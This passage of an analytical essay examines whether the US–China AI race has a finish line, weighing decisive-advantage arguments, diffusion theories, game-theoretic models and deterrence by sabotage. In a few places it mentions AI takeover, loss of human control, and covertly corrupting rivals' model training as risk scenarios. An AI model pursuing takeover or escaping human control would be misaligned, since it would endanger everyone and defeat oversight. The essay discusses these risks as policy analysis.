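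"Acquiring" suggests that the United States would gain AGI at a definite moment. But the commission's definition of AGI combines two standards: AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, and AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that equaled the best physicists without surpassing them would meet only the lower standard. The commission also described the goal as "U.S. AGI leadership", which a country could lose after acquiring AGI.

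In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that circulated widely in Washington, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) gave a fuller account of why being first would matter. He treated superintelligence as the decisive threshold, writing in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, set a slightly lower threshold in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just come close to the performance of leading American models at lower cost, and some people concluded that US restrictions on selling chips to China had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the restrictions now mattered more. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would take millions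 of chips to build. He was certain that several American companies would have that many, but not that China would.

If China got the chips, Amodei expected a "bipolar" world. He thought the balance might not last, because China could put more talent and money into military uses and take a commanding lead. If China didn't get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He said it was possible that they would use it to build still better AI and make their lead last. His finish line applies only to countries, so if several American companies crossed it together, they would still compete with each other.

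Mark Zuckerberg's view in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, is harder to classify. He writes that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months, that even a two-month lead is very valuable, and that delaying American releases by a month could cede the lead. These claims don't require a finish line, but he also fears that a self-improving AI might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of computing. A company with such an AI and 2 percent of the world's computing power would have about twice the effective power of everyone else combined, and its system could become what he calls the "singular superintelligence".

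Zuckerberg wants to prevent this, partly by having several companies reach self-improvement, the finish line he describes, at about the same time. The danger also depends on rivals failing to copy the improvement. If they copied it as quickly as he says they copy everything else, the danger would last only months, and the outcome would depend on what the leader could do in that time.

### The argument for a decisive lead

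Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing, but they first set out what its supporters believe. They find four assumptions:

1. It is technically feasible to build AGI, or something similarly powerful, soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gains that advantage.
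4. Some other actor is racing to AGI already, or is likely to.

The strongest argument that AI is a race assumes that AGI will arrive within a few years and that recursive self-improvement will then speed up progress. Lawfare reported that Aschenbrenner expected AGI as soon as 2027. A lead of a few months matters little at an ordinary pace, but at the faster pace the same lead could be the difference between AI at roughly the human level and AI well above it. The leader would in effect have billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, inventing weapons day and night.

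Aschenbrenner's main evidence that such a lead would be decisive is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a hundred hours of ground fighting. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive.

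The arithmetic of the Gulf War comparison works for a lead of years. If military technology advances ten times as fast as usual, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. But a three-month lead equals only two and a half years, and progress would have to be eighty times as fast as usual for it to equal 20. Aschenbrenner says that a lead of months could be decisive, but only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. He suggests that the first superintelligences might then be enough on their own, for example by hacking an enemy's forces into paralysis. This is a much stronger assumption than the Gulf War comparison requires.

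China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence could find even the quietest submarines, send swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles, and build enough interceptors to stop the rest. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider a similar case. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, a century's worth of progress would arrive by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines first deployed. But they offer this as an illustration. They list whether and when AI will speed up military science among the open technical questions, and none of the security experts they interviewed felt confident predicting the future.

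The word "decisive" is also ambiguous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, an advantage large enough for complete world domination. The Gulf War was decisive on the battlefield, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for twelve more years. Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that the coalition chose not to march on Baghdad. Still, winning a war would lead to ruling the world only if the winner were able and willing to occupy or coerce everyone else.

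Aschenbrenner argues that it matters who wins because a dictatorship with superintelligence might never fall. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police who might disobey them. With superintelligence, he argues, a dictator could replace both with obedient machines and use AI to detect disloyalty. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what China's rulers intend, but he isn't willing to depend on their restraint. His argument doesn't require China to be racing already. In 2024 he wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI".

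If all four assumptions hold, even governments that dislike racing have a reason to do it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show this with a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Two countries get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country therefore scores higher by racing, whether the other races (2 instead of 0) or not (4 instead of 3). But if both race, both end up worse off than if neither had. Only the order of the scores matters, not their exact values. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then dispute the payoffs, because they think racing makes a catastrophe for everyone more likely.

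Aschenbrenner also takes the danger seriously, and he uses it to argue for getting ahead. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make its AI safer, while a country with a two-month lead would have no margin. He thinks a treaty would be too unstable to provide that margin, since either side could gain so much by breaking it. The argument works only if the leader uses part of its lead to work on safety when the time comes.

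The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from reaching AGI to dominating everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability and point out that level 30 might dominate level 15 without dominating level 29. In that case no level is decisive by itself, and the leader wins only by getting far enough ahead. AI competition has no time limit, so if the required gap never opened up, the race would continue. Anyone who names AGI as the finish line therefore needs to explain why the runner-up would be so far behind when the leader reaches it.

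### Room to pull ahead

The finish-line view also assumes that AI capability has no ceiling below the decisive point. If there were a ceiling just above the best humans, the leader would reach it and stop there while the others caught up.

The race view can allow for a ceiling on progress. Aschenbrenner grants that nobody knows the limits of science or how much various frictions would slow progress, but he argues that "no godlike advances are necessary". The Gulf War supports this, because the coalition won with guided bombs, better sensors and better tank sights, all products of ordinary engineering.

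But a ceiling on AI capability is different from a limit on what capability can accomplish. An AI could be far more capable than any person and still fail to find a submarine if the sea hid its traces well enough. It could design an excellent interceptor in an afternoon and then have to wait for factories to build thousands of them. Pruet and colleagues optimistically conclude from the history of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, that it will solve any problem where success can be measured, given enough computing power and data. This conclusion doesn't apply well to a disarming strike on a nuclear power, because nobody can practice one except in simulation, and an attacker would have to trust the simulation completely.

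### Disagreement about whether AGI has arrived

AGI has no agreed definition, and technology executives also disagree about how near it is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote two of them from early 2025. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was confident that his company knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said human-level AI was "probably three to five years away". Amodei avoids the term AGI and calls it "marketing talk", according to Windows Central.

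In March 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he thought AGI had already been achieved. Hassabis estimated that it was still roughly two to four years away. Fridman had asked Huang about an AI that could build a technology company worth a billion dollars, which is a much easier test than surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. If Huang was right by that test, AGI in his sense was not a finish line, because reaching it had not given anybody a decisive advantage.

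The expected dates have also moved slightly. In 2024 Amodei wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could come "as early as 2026". In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he thought "powerful AI" might be one to two years away. Since 2026 was only the earliest date he gave, this is weak evidence against his forecast.

Supporters of the finish-line view can answer that it doesn't matter whether an AI is called AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count any AI powerful enough to give a decisive strategic advantage as a possible target of the race, which defines the finish line by what the winner can do to the losers. This is a good answer to the dispute over definitions, since a country could lose its independence to a rival's AI even if no one had agreed on whether that AI was AGI.

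However, nobody can see this finish line in advance. Unlike the Manhattan Project, a program to acquire a decisive strategic advantage would have no clear test of success, short of using the advantage or threatening to. Its managers could never rule out that the next month's lead would be decisive, so they would always have a reason to hurry.

### Three prizes

Much of the talk about winning makes sense without a finish line, because "winning" can refer to three different prizes: military dominance, control of standards and platforms, and economic gain. The White House promised control of standards, economic benefits and military benefits in a single sentence of the Action Plan. Only lasting military dominance needs a finish line, because only a dominant power could stop everyone else from competing. That prize also worries Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that export controls were meant to prevent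 China from gaining military dominance, and that China should still share in AI's benefits for science and medicine.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that the winner "ends up building the AI rails for the world", by which he meant standards and platforms. When the White House (2025) released the Action Plan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" and similarly wanted the world to keep running on American technology.

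Railways show how such a prize can last without a finish line. In nineteenth-century Britain, the Great Western Railway used a wider track gauge than most other lines. Its trains were fast, but it gave up its gauge in 1892. The narrower gauge won because it had far more miles of track, not because of a new invention or faster engines. It did not spread everywhere, since Russia and Spain kept gauges of their own. AI platforms might become entrenched in the same way, through the number of people and businesses that build on them, so a company could win with AI slightly worse than its rival's.

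Economic gain is even easier to share. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic had laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Both companies can be worth that much at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as a reason not to call such a competition a race, writing that "there is no GDP race".

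However, economic gain can lead to military dominance. Aschenbrenner thinks that AI and robots could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. If one of two equal economies grew by 30 percent a year and the other by 3 percent, the first would be about ten times as large after a decade and could build far more weapons. But this would happen only if the slower country went ten years without adopting the same technology.

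People who agree that there is a race can therefore want opposite policies. In January 2026, the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reported that Amodei compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". (He has since become the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down.) The administration may have had several motives, including revenue, but selling the chips fits the goal of having the world, including Chinese companies, run on American technology. The sales are very hard to justify if a lead of a few months could decide who dominates whom.

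## The view that AI competition has no finish line

### What Jensen Huang means by winning

Jensen Huang, the best-known advocate of the view that AI competition never ends, runs Nvidia, which stood to profit from those sales. He has led the company since co-founding it 33 years ago, except for eleven days in November 2026. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported his resignation on 12 November, and Nvidia announced on 23 November that its board had reinstated him.

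In April 2025, Huang told reporters in Washington that China was very close behind the United States, and added, "Remember, this is a long-term, infinite race," according to Cove's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is ‘right behind’ in AI*. A long-term race can still end, so "infinite" is the stronger claim. Later that year, he called it only "a very long-term race" on a podcast covered in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says the US needs to go compete on AI chips*.

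He also often talks about winning. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* reports that in late October 2025 he said America could lose but was well ahead. About a week later he told the *Financial Times* that "China is going to win the AI race", and complained about new regulations in American states and Chinese energy subsidies for companies that used Chinese chips. Within hours he said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind" and that it was vital for America to win "by racing ahead and winning developers worldwide".

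These remarks are hard to reconcile as forecasts, but they make sense together if winning means having the most developers and customers. At the October conference, Huang had wanted the United States to win 80 percent of the global AI market, and a market share has to be defended indefinitely.

In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang still said that "America must win the global AI competition", and his first principle was that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology. But *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing by saying that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that the race was not simply about market share.

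Nvidia's history helps explain Huang's idea of winning. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, from March 2026, he describes how the company put CUDA, its system for programming its chips, on every graphics card it sold to gamers. Gamers wouldn't pay extra for it. Nvidia's costs rose by half, its market value fell to about $1.5 billion, and the decision took a decade to pay off. By then researchers everywhere had the cards and were using them for deep learning. Huang concludes that the number of machines already in use decides which computer architecture wins, and that elegance hardly matters. Much the same was true of Britain's railway gauges. But if he is right, a contest without a finish line can still have a winner who is very hard to dislodge, and calling the contest "infinite" can obscure that.

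In 2026 Huang talked more about using AI than about selling it. He said in the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026) that the United States had benefited from the last industrial revolution "not because we invented it, but because we applied it". His greatest concern was that frightened Americans wouldn't use AI. In *黄仁勋：未来的世界必然是开源与闭源模型并存*, a report for the Chinese news site ifeng on an interview that July, 林 (2026) summarized Huang's view that the real challenge is now to spread AI quickly through every industry rather than to cross a finish line first.

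At the Milken event Huang also came close to answering the argument for a decisive strategic advantage. When the interviewer asked about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software, Huang replied that the defense against a "super force" is "an abundance of cheap force", by which he meant large numbers of inexpensive open-source models watching for intrusions. He said a defender can't count on having better AI than the attacker, but can count on having more of it. This is a reasonable point about ordinary hackers but less convincing about a superintelligence, because having more models is no use against a method of attack that none of them can recognize.

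Huang also says that superintelligence already exists in particular fields. *黄仁勋播客现场突然接到特朗普电话，怒斥AI末日论纯属瞎编* (林, 2026) reports a September 2026 interview in which his examples included models that predict protein structures and Nvidia's own system for self-driving cars. This is consistent with his claim that the race is infinite, because he uses "superintelligence" narrowly. If it means outdoing people at one task, chess programs reached it decades ago and the competition carried on. But the people who believe in a finish line have in mind AI that could also do AI research and design weapons, and a protein model such as AlphaFold can do neither. The existence of superintelligence in Huang's narrow sense is therefore poor evidence that the race has no finish line.

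### Leaky knowledge and the atomic bomb

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue more systematically in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that there is no finish line. They describe military AI as a steady accumulation of dangerous capabilities. Weapons have always spread from the country that invented them to others able to build them, and they expect AI to spread faster because it is easier to copy. A leader could therefore win for good only by conquering its rival, by destroying the rival's ability to do AI research and keeping watch indefinitely, or by threatening annihilation credibly enough to force permanent submission.

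Arbel and Tokson think that a politician who wants to use AI to coerce other countries should say so openly instead of talking about winning a race. That seems right, but it doesn't show that there is no finish line. Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead would be decisive because of what its holder could do to everyone else. If such coercion would work, there is a finish line, and the objection to crossing it is moral. Arbel and Tokson also object on practical grounds that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so even very advanced AI might be unable to disable them.

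Their other main argument is that AI developers learn from their rivals' advances. Unlike a runner, a developer that speeds up may help its competitors keep pace. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the method secret. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, which had been the main uncertainty, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

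Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last. A few countries have led for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and craft knowledge that nobody can learn from a paper. But AI runs on chips made with this lithography, so export controls of the kind Amodei defends may slow rivals even after they have learned every idea.

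Arbel and Tokson disagree with Huang about the economic prize. They find few network effects in AI products, meaning a model does not become much more useful to one customer when others use it too. Customers switch when another model is cheaper or more convenient. Huang thinks a large installed base keeps customers from leaving. Both views may be right, since Huang is describing chips and the software written for them, while Arbel and Tokson are mostly describing the models that run on those chips.

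Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* likewise argues that neither America nor China can achieve true dominance in technology. It criticizes the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. The AI Action Plan does not name a finish line, though its comparison with the space race can be read as implying one.

Dan Wang, who writes about China's technology industry, accepts that AI matters enormously but doubts that it offers a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes his 2025 annual letter. Wang judges that Chinese developers are behind American ones, but not by years. If an American laboratory built superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably follow soon, so the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, "unless the DSA is decisive immediately".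 He prefers to speak of winning "the AI future", which for America means building more power stations, reviving manufacturing and getting companies and workers to use AI.

The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use the bomb to stop the Soviet program. This shows that a country can let an enormous military lead lapse, though not that every country would. Sam Roggeveen, who quotes the letter for the Lowy Institute, points out that the race for the bomb mattered a great deal during the Second World War, when Germany or Japan might have built it first, but that coming second mattered less in the Cold War. He concludes that whether AI competition is a race depends partly on whether America and China are in a struggle for survival, which is a fact about their relations that can't be inferred from the technology.

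### Ding on who gains from a new technology

Huang's remark about the industrial revolution resembles a theory that the political scientist Jeffrey Ding developed in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that the most important technologies are general-purpose ones, such as electricity, which nearly every industry can use, and that the country that spreads such a technology through its whole economy gains the most. Many scholars had assumed instead that a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry and keeping the profits from its inventions. Spreading a general-purpose technology takes decades and requires what Ding calls skill infrastructure: schools, standards and many competent engineers, most of whom work far from the scientific frontier.

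One of his cases is the period from 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy. Germany did not take the lead, even though it dominated a new industry. An English student, William Perkin, had discovered a commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but German companies made most of the world's dyes by 1914. German universities also trained many of the best chemists. But dyes were a small part of any economy, and chemistry did not change how most goods were made.

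Machine tools such as powered lathes and milling machines could cut metal so accurately that parts were interchangeable, and workers no longer had to file each piece to fit. British engineers had invented many of the early machines, but American manufacturers used them to make guns, then sewing machines, then bicycles and eventually cars, all of which needed metal cut in similar ways.

The Americans could do this because their colleges and technical institutes trained mechanical engineers in large numbers. From 1862 the federal government gave land to the states to fund the colleges. Engineers also agreed on standard screw threads, so that a bolt from one workshop would fit a nut from another. Ding concludes that the United States pulled ahead because its industries adopted machinery more widely than Britain's or Germany's did, even though it did not lead the world in science.

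The United States also had a vast home market, plentiful raw materials and high wages that made machines worth buying, and it is hard to separate the effects of these from the effect of the engineers. Ding's case is stronger because he finds the same pattern elsewhere. Japan dominated important parts of the electronics industry in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, but it never did. Huang's version of the history is a bit less precise. According to 林, he cited Maxwell and Ampère, who worked on electricity and magnetism in Europe, as inventors whose work America put to better use. But much of what American factories gained from electric motors came in the 1920s, when the country was already ahead.

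Ding's theory concerns economic power over decades, so it can't rule out a sudden military advantage. It also assumes that a technology spreads as fast as people learn to use it. If an AI could do the work of the engineers who install it, a country would need fewer schools to train them. Managers would still have to trust the AI, and somebody would have to accept liability when it failed, but the delay might be much shorter than it was for machine tools.

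### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society but took decades to do it. They argue that different things limit how fast AI methods improve, how fast companies turn those methods into products, and how fast people and organizations adopt the products. A model might pass the bar exam on the day of its release, but a law firm still has to find out which tasks the model does reliably and then reorganize its own work.

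When factories electrified, owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the factory floor, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption of AI to be slowest where mistakes can kill people, as in hospitals, because nobody will, or should, rely on a system there without long testing.

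People who hold this view also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. An AI's power depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. On this view, having the best model doesn't by itself give a developer control over anything, and a government that wants to benefit from AI should care more about how its hospitals and ministries use it than about which developer ranks first.

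In a September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor corrected readers who had taken "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. Two months later they published a list of points on which they agree with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superhuman. Both sides accepted that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, and that strong AGI would not be normal if someone built and deployed it in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen, but they accept that such a threshold could matter. Their remaining disagreement with people who expect a finish line is about whether and when AI will cross it.

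### Self-improvement as a possible threshold

The no-finish-line view makes three assumptions: that AI progress is continuous, that adoption is the bottleneck, and that no threshold changes how the competition works. Not all its defenders need the first two. Arbel and Tokson could give up the claim about adoption, because they rely mainly on copying. Ding could accept that one country has a lasting lead in invention, because he thinks invention matters less than adoption. Continuity also doesn't rule out very fast progress. All of them need the third assumption, and recursive self-improvement is the most serious challenge to it, because the first developer to achieve it might get far ahead before anyone had copied or adopted its AI.

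Arbel and Tokson reply that a lasting lead would require exponential growth, while diminishing returns are the norm in technology. They cite scaling laws, the measured relation between a model's performance and the computing power used to train it. Under these laws, each further improvement requires multiplying the computing power. They also expect hardware and electricity to become the limits, and think rivals would catch up soon after the rivals' own systems began to improve themselves.

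How a lead changes over time depends on the returns to each round of improvement. Suppose two developers improve their AI in rounds, the follower starts two rounds late, and each developer's first round adds 10 points of capability. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, the leader is 15 points ahead when the follower starts but less than a tenth of a point ahead eight rounds later. If each later round adds 10 percent more than the one before, the lead grows from 21 points to about 45 over the same period.

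Existing scaling laws don't show which case is closer to the truth, because they describe what happens when a developer adds computing power to a given method, whereas an AI doing research would look for better methods. Even in the first case, the leader has a large advantage for a few rounds. If it used those rounds to disable its rivals, as Aschenbrenner expects, they would never get their eight. Diminishing returns are a good objection to the claim that a lead would last on its own, but a weaker one to Aschenbrenner's argument.

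Huang, who rejects warnings of human extinction, also thinks the phrase "recursive self-improvement" makes ordinary engineering sound mysterious. In 林's account, he describes it as familiar techniques, such as training models on data that other models generate and rewarding them for good answers. Any resulting product would still have to pass tests before it went on sale. The description may be accurate, but it leaves open how fast the techniques will work when AI applies them to itself. Tests before sale limit only what customers receive. Self-improvement would happen inside a company's own laboratory, where the company could use an untested model to build the next one.

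Narayanan and Kapoor's framework provides a better reply. Faster research on methods would not speed up the later stages, because a hospital doesn't reorganize any sooner when a laboratory has a better model. This argument works well for the economic prize but less well for cyberattacks. An attacker can launch one without waiting for the victim to adopt anything, though the attacker's own government would still have to trust the system enough to use it.

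Arbel and Tokson concede the most about superintelligence. They write that its strategic advantages are "potentially enormous" and that it might give a nation capabilities that humans could not counter. They answer that building it before anyone can make it safe would be reckless, "a race toward a brick wall". That may be an excellent reason not to compete, but the metaphor still implies that the race has an endpoint.

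### No finish line, or none that anyone can see

The claim that AI competition has no finish line is a forecast, whereas the claim that nobody can see one is only about what people know. The second claim could be true even if a finish line were a few months away, so it doesn't establish the first.

These authors often move between the two claims. Arbel and Tokson assert the stronger one, that "no such endpoint exists", but what they concede about superintelligence supports only the weaker one. Wang writes that there is no race "with a clear end point", which could mean either. Huang makes the stronger claim with the word "infinite", but offers little evidence for it beyond the history of other technologies.

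AI has already passed many thresholds that people once thought momentous, and the competition went on each time. This is some evidence that it will also go on after the next one, and anyone who expects otherwise needs to explain why. The finish-line view's explanation is that earlier systems could not take over the research that produced them. Past thresholds are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a system could.

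If there is no finish line, a government can concentrate on training people and spreading AI through the economy, and need not worry much about losing a few months' lead. If there may be one that nobody can see, those are still good policies, but the government also needs a way to notice when a developer is getting close to it. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept this, since they agreed with the *AI 2027* team that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

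## The view that the race can end with everyone losing

Arbel and Tokson's image of a race toward a brick wall fits the third description of AI competition, in which every contestant could lose. People who describe it this way mostly agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence would be enormously powerful, but they doubt that the first country or company to build it would benefit.

### Racing against one's own interest

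In "AI Is Not an Arms Race", a 2023 essay for *TIME*, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued that going fast may be a mistake even for someone entirely selfish. In a classic arms race, each side does better by arming, whatever the other side does. Grace instead compared AI to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by stepping carefully. Someone who sprints might get there first, or might break the ice and fall in.

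In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) answers the objection that AI companies and governments are racing, and say so, by distinguishing what people are doing from what their situation rewards. Chess champions could play furiously at an event where all the prizes were for checkers, but their strategy would be wrong. The distinction matters because people use the race to justify endangering others and not even trying to persuade rivals to slow down. Neither justification works unless going faster is actually in the racer's interest. Her new comparison is with cities that each haul a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city has no reason to want the biggest horse just because other cities are hauling theirs in.

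Whether racing is the better choice depends on how much it adds to the danger and how bad it is to come second. Suppose a government values a safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. If it holds back, the rival wins unless there is a disaster, which has a 10 percent chance, so the expected value is 0.45. If it races, it has an even chance of winning, so a race that ends safely is worth 0.75 on average. Racing is therefore better only if the chance of disaster in a race is below 40 percent.

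The answer changes with other numbers. If the rival is so reckless that the chance of disaster is already 35 percent, and joining the race raises it only to 40 percent, the government should join. If the government considers defeat as bad as extinction, it should race almost regardless of the chance of disaster. So Grace's argument works best against people who expect a rival's victory to be unpleasant but survivable. It can support little more than her claim that going fast is "not clearly" good.

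### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of a race to superintelligence. The first is that the country that starts it may lose. At most one side can win, and nothing guarantees it will be the United States. If an American sprint provoked China into racing too, China would become a more dangerous rival.

The second danger is war. As AI speeds up combat, leaders have less time to think in a crisis, and a country that fears falling behind may let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union came close to this with its "dead hand" system for retaliating after an attack on its leadership. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each think they were stronger. One might enter a confrontation unaware that a cyberattack had disabled its weapons.

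A government might also attack to stop a rival from getting too far ahead. Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt this. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's program, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and its leaders might do so again if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Even before then, the two countries could fight over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

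The third danger is that humans lose control, the outcome that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. A race makes this more likely because developers can build powerful AI faster and more easily if they ignore safety. Racing also leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together.

Rendall and colleagues also worry that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten developers can each build a superintelligence, and each judges for itself whether doing so is safe. If each has only a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it means that each additional developer adds to the danger even if all of them mean well.

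Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who co-wrote the triple-risk paper with a third author, add other ways everyone could lose. A small group that controlled AGI could use it to dominate everyone else. A series of smaller disruptions could leave society too weak to recover from the next one. Or people could gradually cede control to AI systems that each do as their users ask. They call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, and they count five such risks, including war and a takeover by AI. If each had a 5 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent. The risks are not fully independent, since most of them need AI to become very capable, but rejecting one scenario does not rule out the others.

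### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual case for racing to superintelligence defeats itself, because the assumptions that support it also make racing more dangerous. They grant that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. A government that saw a rival getting close would therefore see a threat to its existence and have a strong reason to attack first. They also argue that the winner's own citizens would not be safe, because whoever ran the project could use the same power against them.

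Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the earlier scores apply (4 for racing alone, 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each if both race, 0 for holding back alone), but any race has a 30 percent chance of ending in a disaster worth 0. Racing alone is then worth 2.8 on average, less than the 3 for mutual restraint, so a government that trusts its rival to hold back does best by holding back too. But if the rival races, racing is worth 1.4 on average and holding back is worth 0. Each government therefore wants to do whatever the other does, and an agreement can last if each trusts the other to keep it.

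This situation is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, but it makes mistrust very dangerous, because a government that wrongly believes its rival is racing will start a race that neither wanted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they reply that nobody has this certainty and that each country's conduct affects what the other does.

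### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that government officials under pressure might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

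Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose relying on deterrence rather than trust, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying and covertly corrupting the training of its models, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. A government that expected this would not make the attempt. The three think the great powers are already roughly in this position, because large data centers are easy to find and hard to defend.

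Several critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied with "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work", and David Abecassis of MIRI wrote about what would have to change for the scheme to deter anyone. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an obvious event, while MAIM requires a government to strike before anything has happened, based on its guess about secret research in another country. Nobody has agreed on which step in that research would justify an attack. Sabotage might also do little more than delay a project that has several data centers and copies of its models. A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed country's computers is also hard to believe, which weakens it as a deterrent.

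The scheme also depends on governments taking superintelligence seriously. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders who think of it as science fiction are unlikely to start a preventive war over it. But such leaders are equally unlikely to threaten one, which removes the protection that MAIM was supposed to offer.

### A model of the race to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a small mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (*AI & Society*, 2016). Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI is safe. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't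 mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows every team's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.8. That would be worth almost 0.8 to it, compared with 0.5 for letting the leader win, so it would overtake. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.4. The second team would then need to go below 0.2 to win, which would be worth less than 0.2, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it no longer gains by overtaking. The leader wins with a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

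In general, if the lead is *D*, the second team overtakes whenever *s* − *D* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader's best safety level is therefore *D*/*e*, or full safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. Halving the enmity to 0.25 would raise the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8, and so would doubling its lead.

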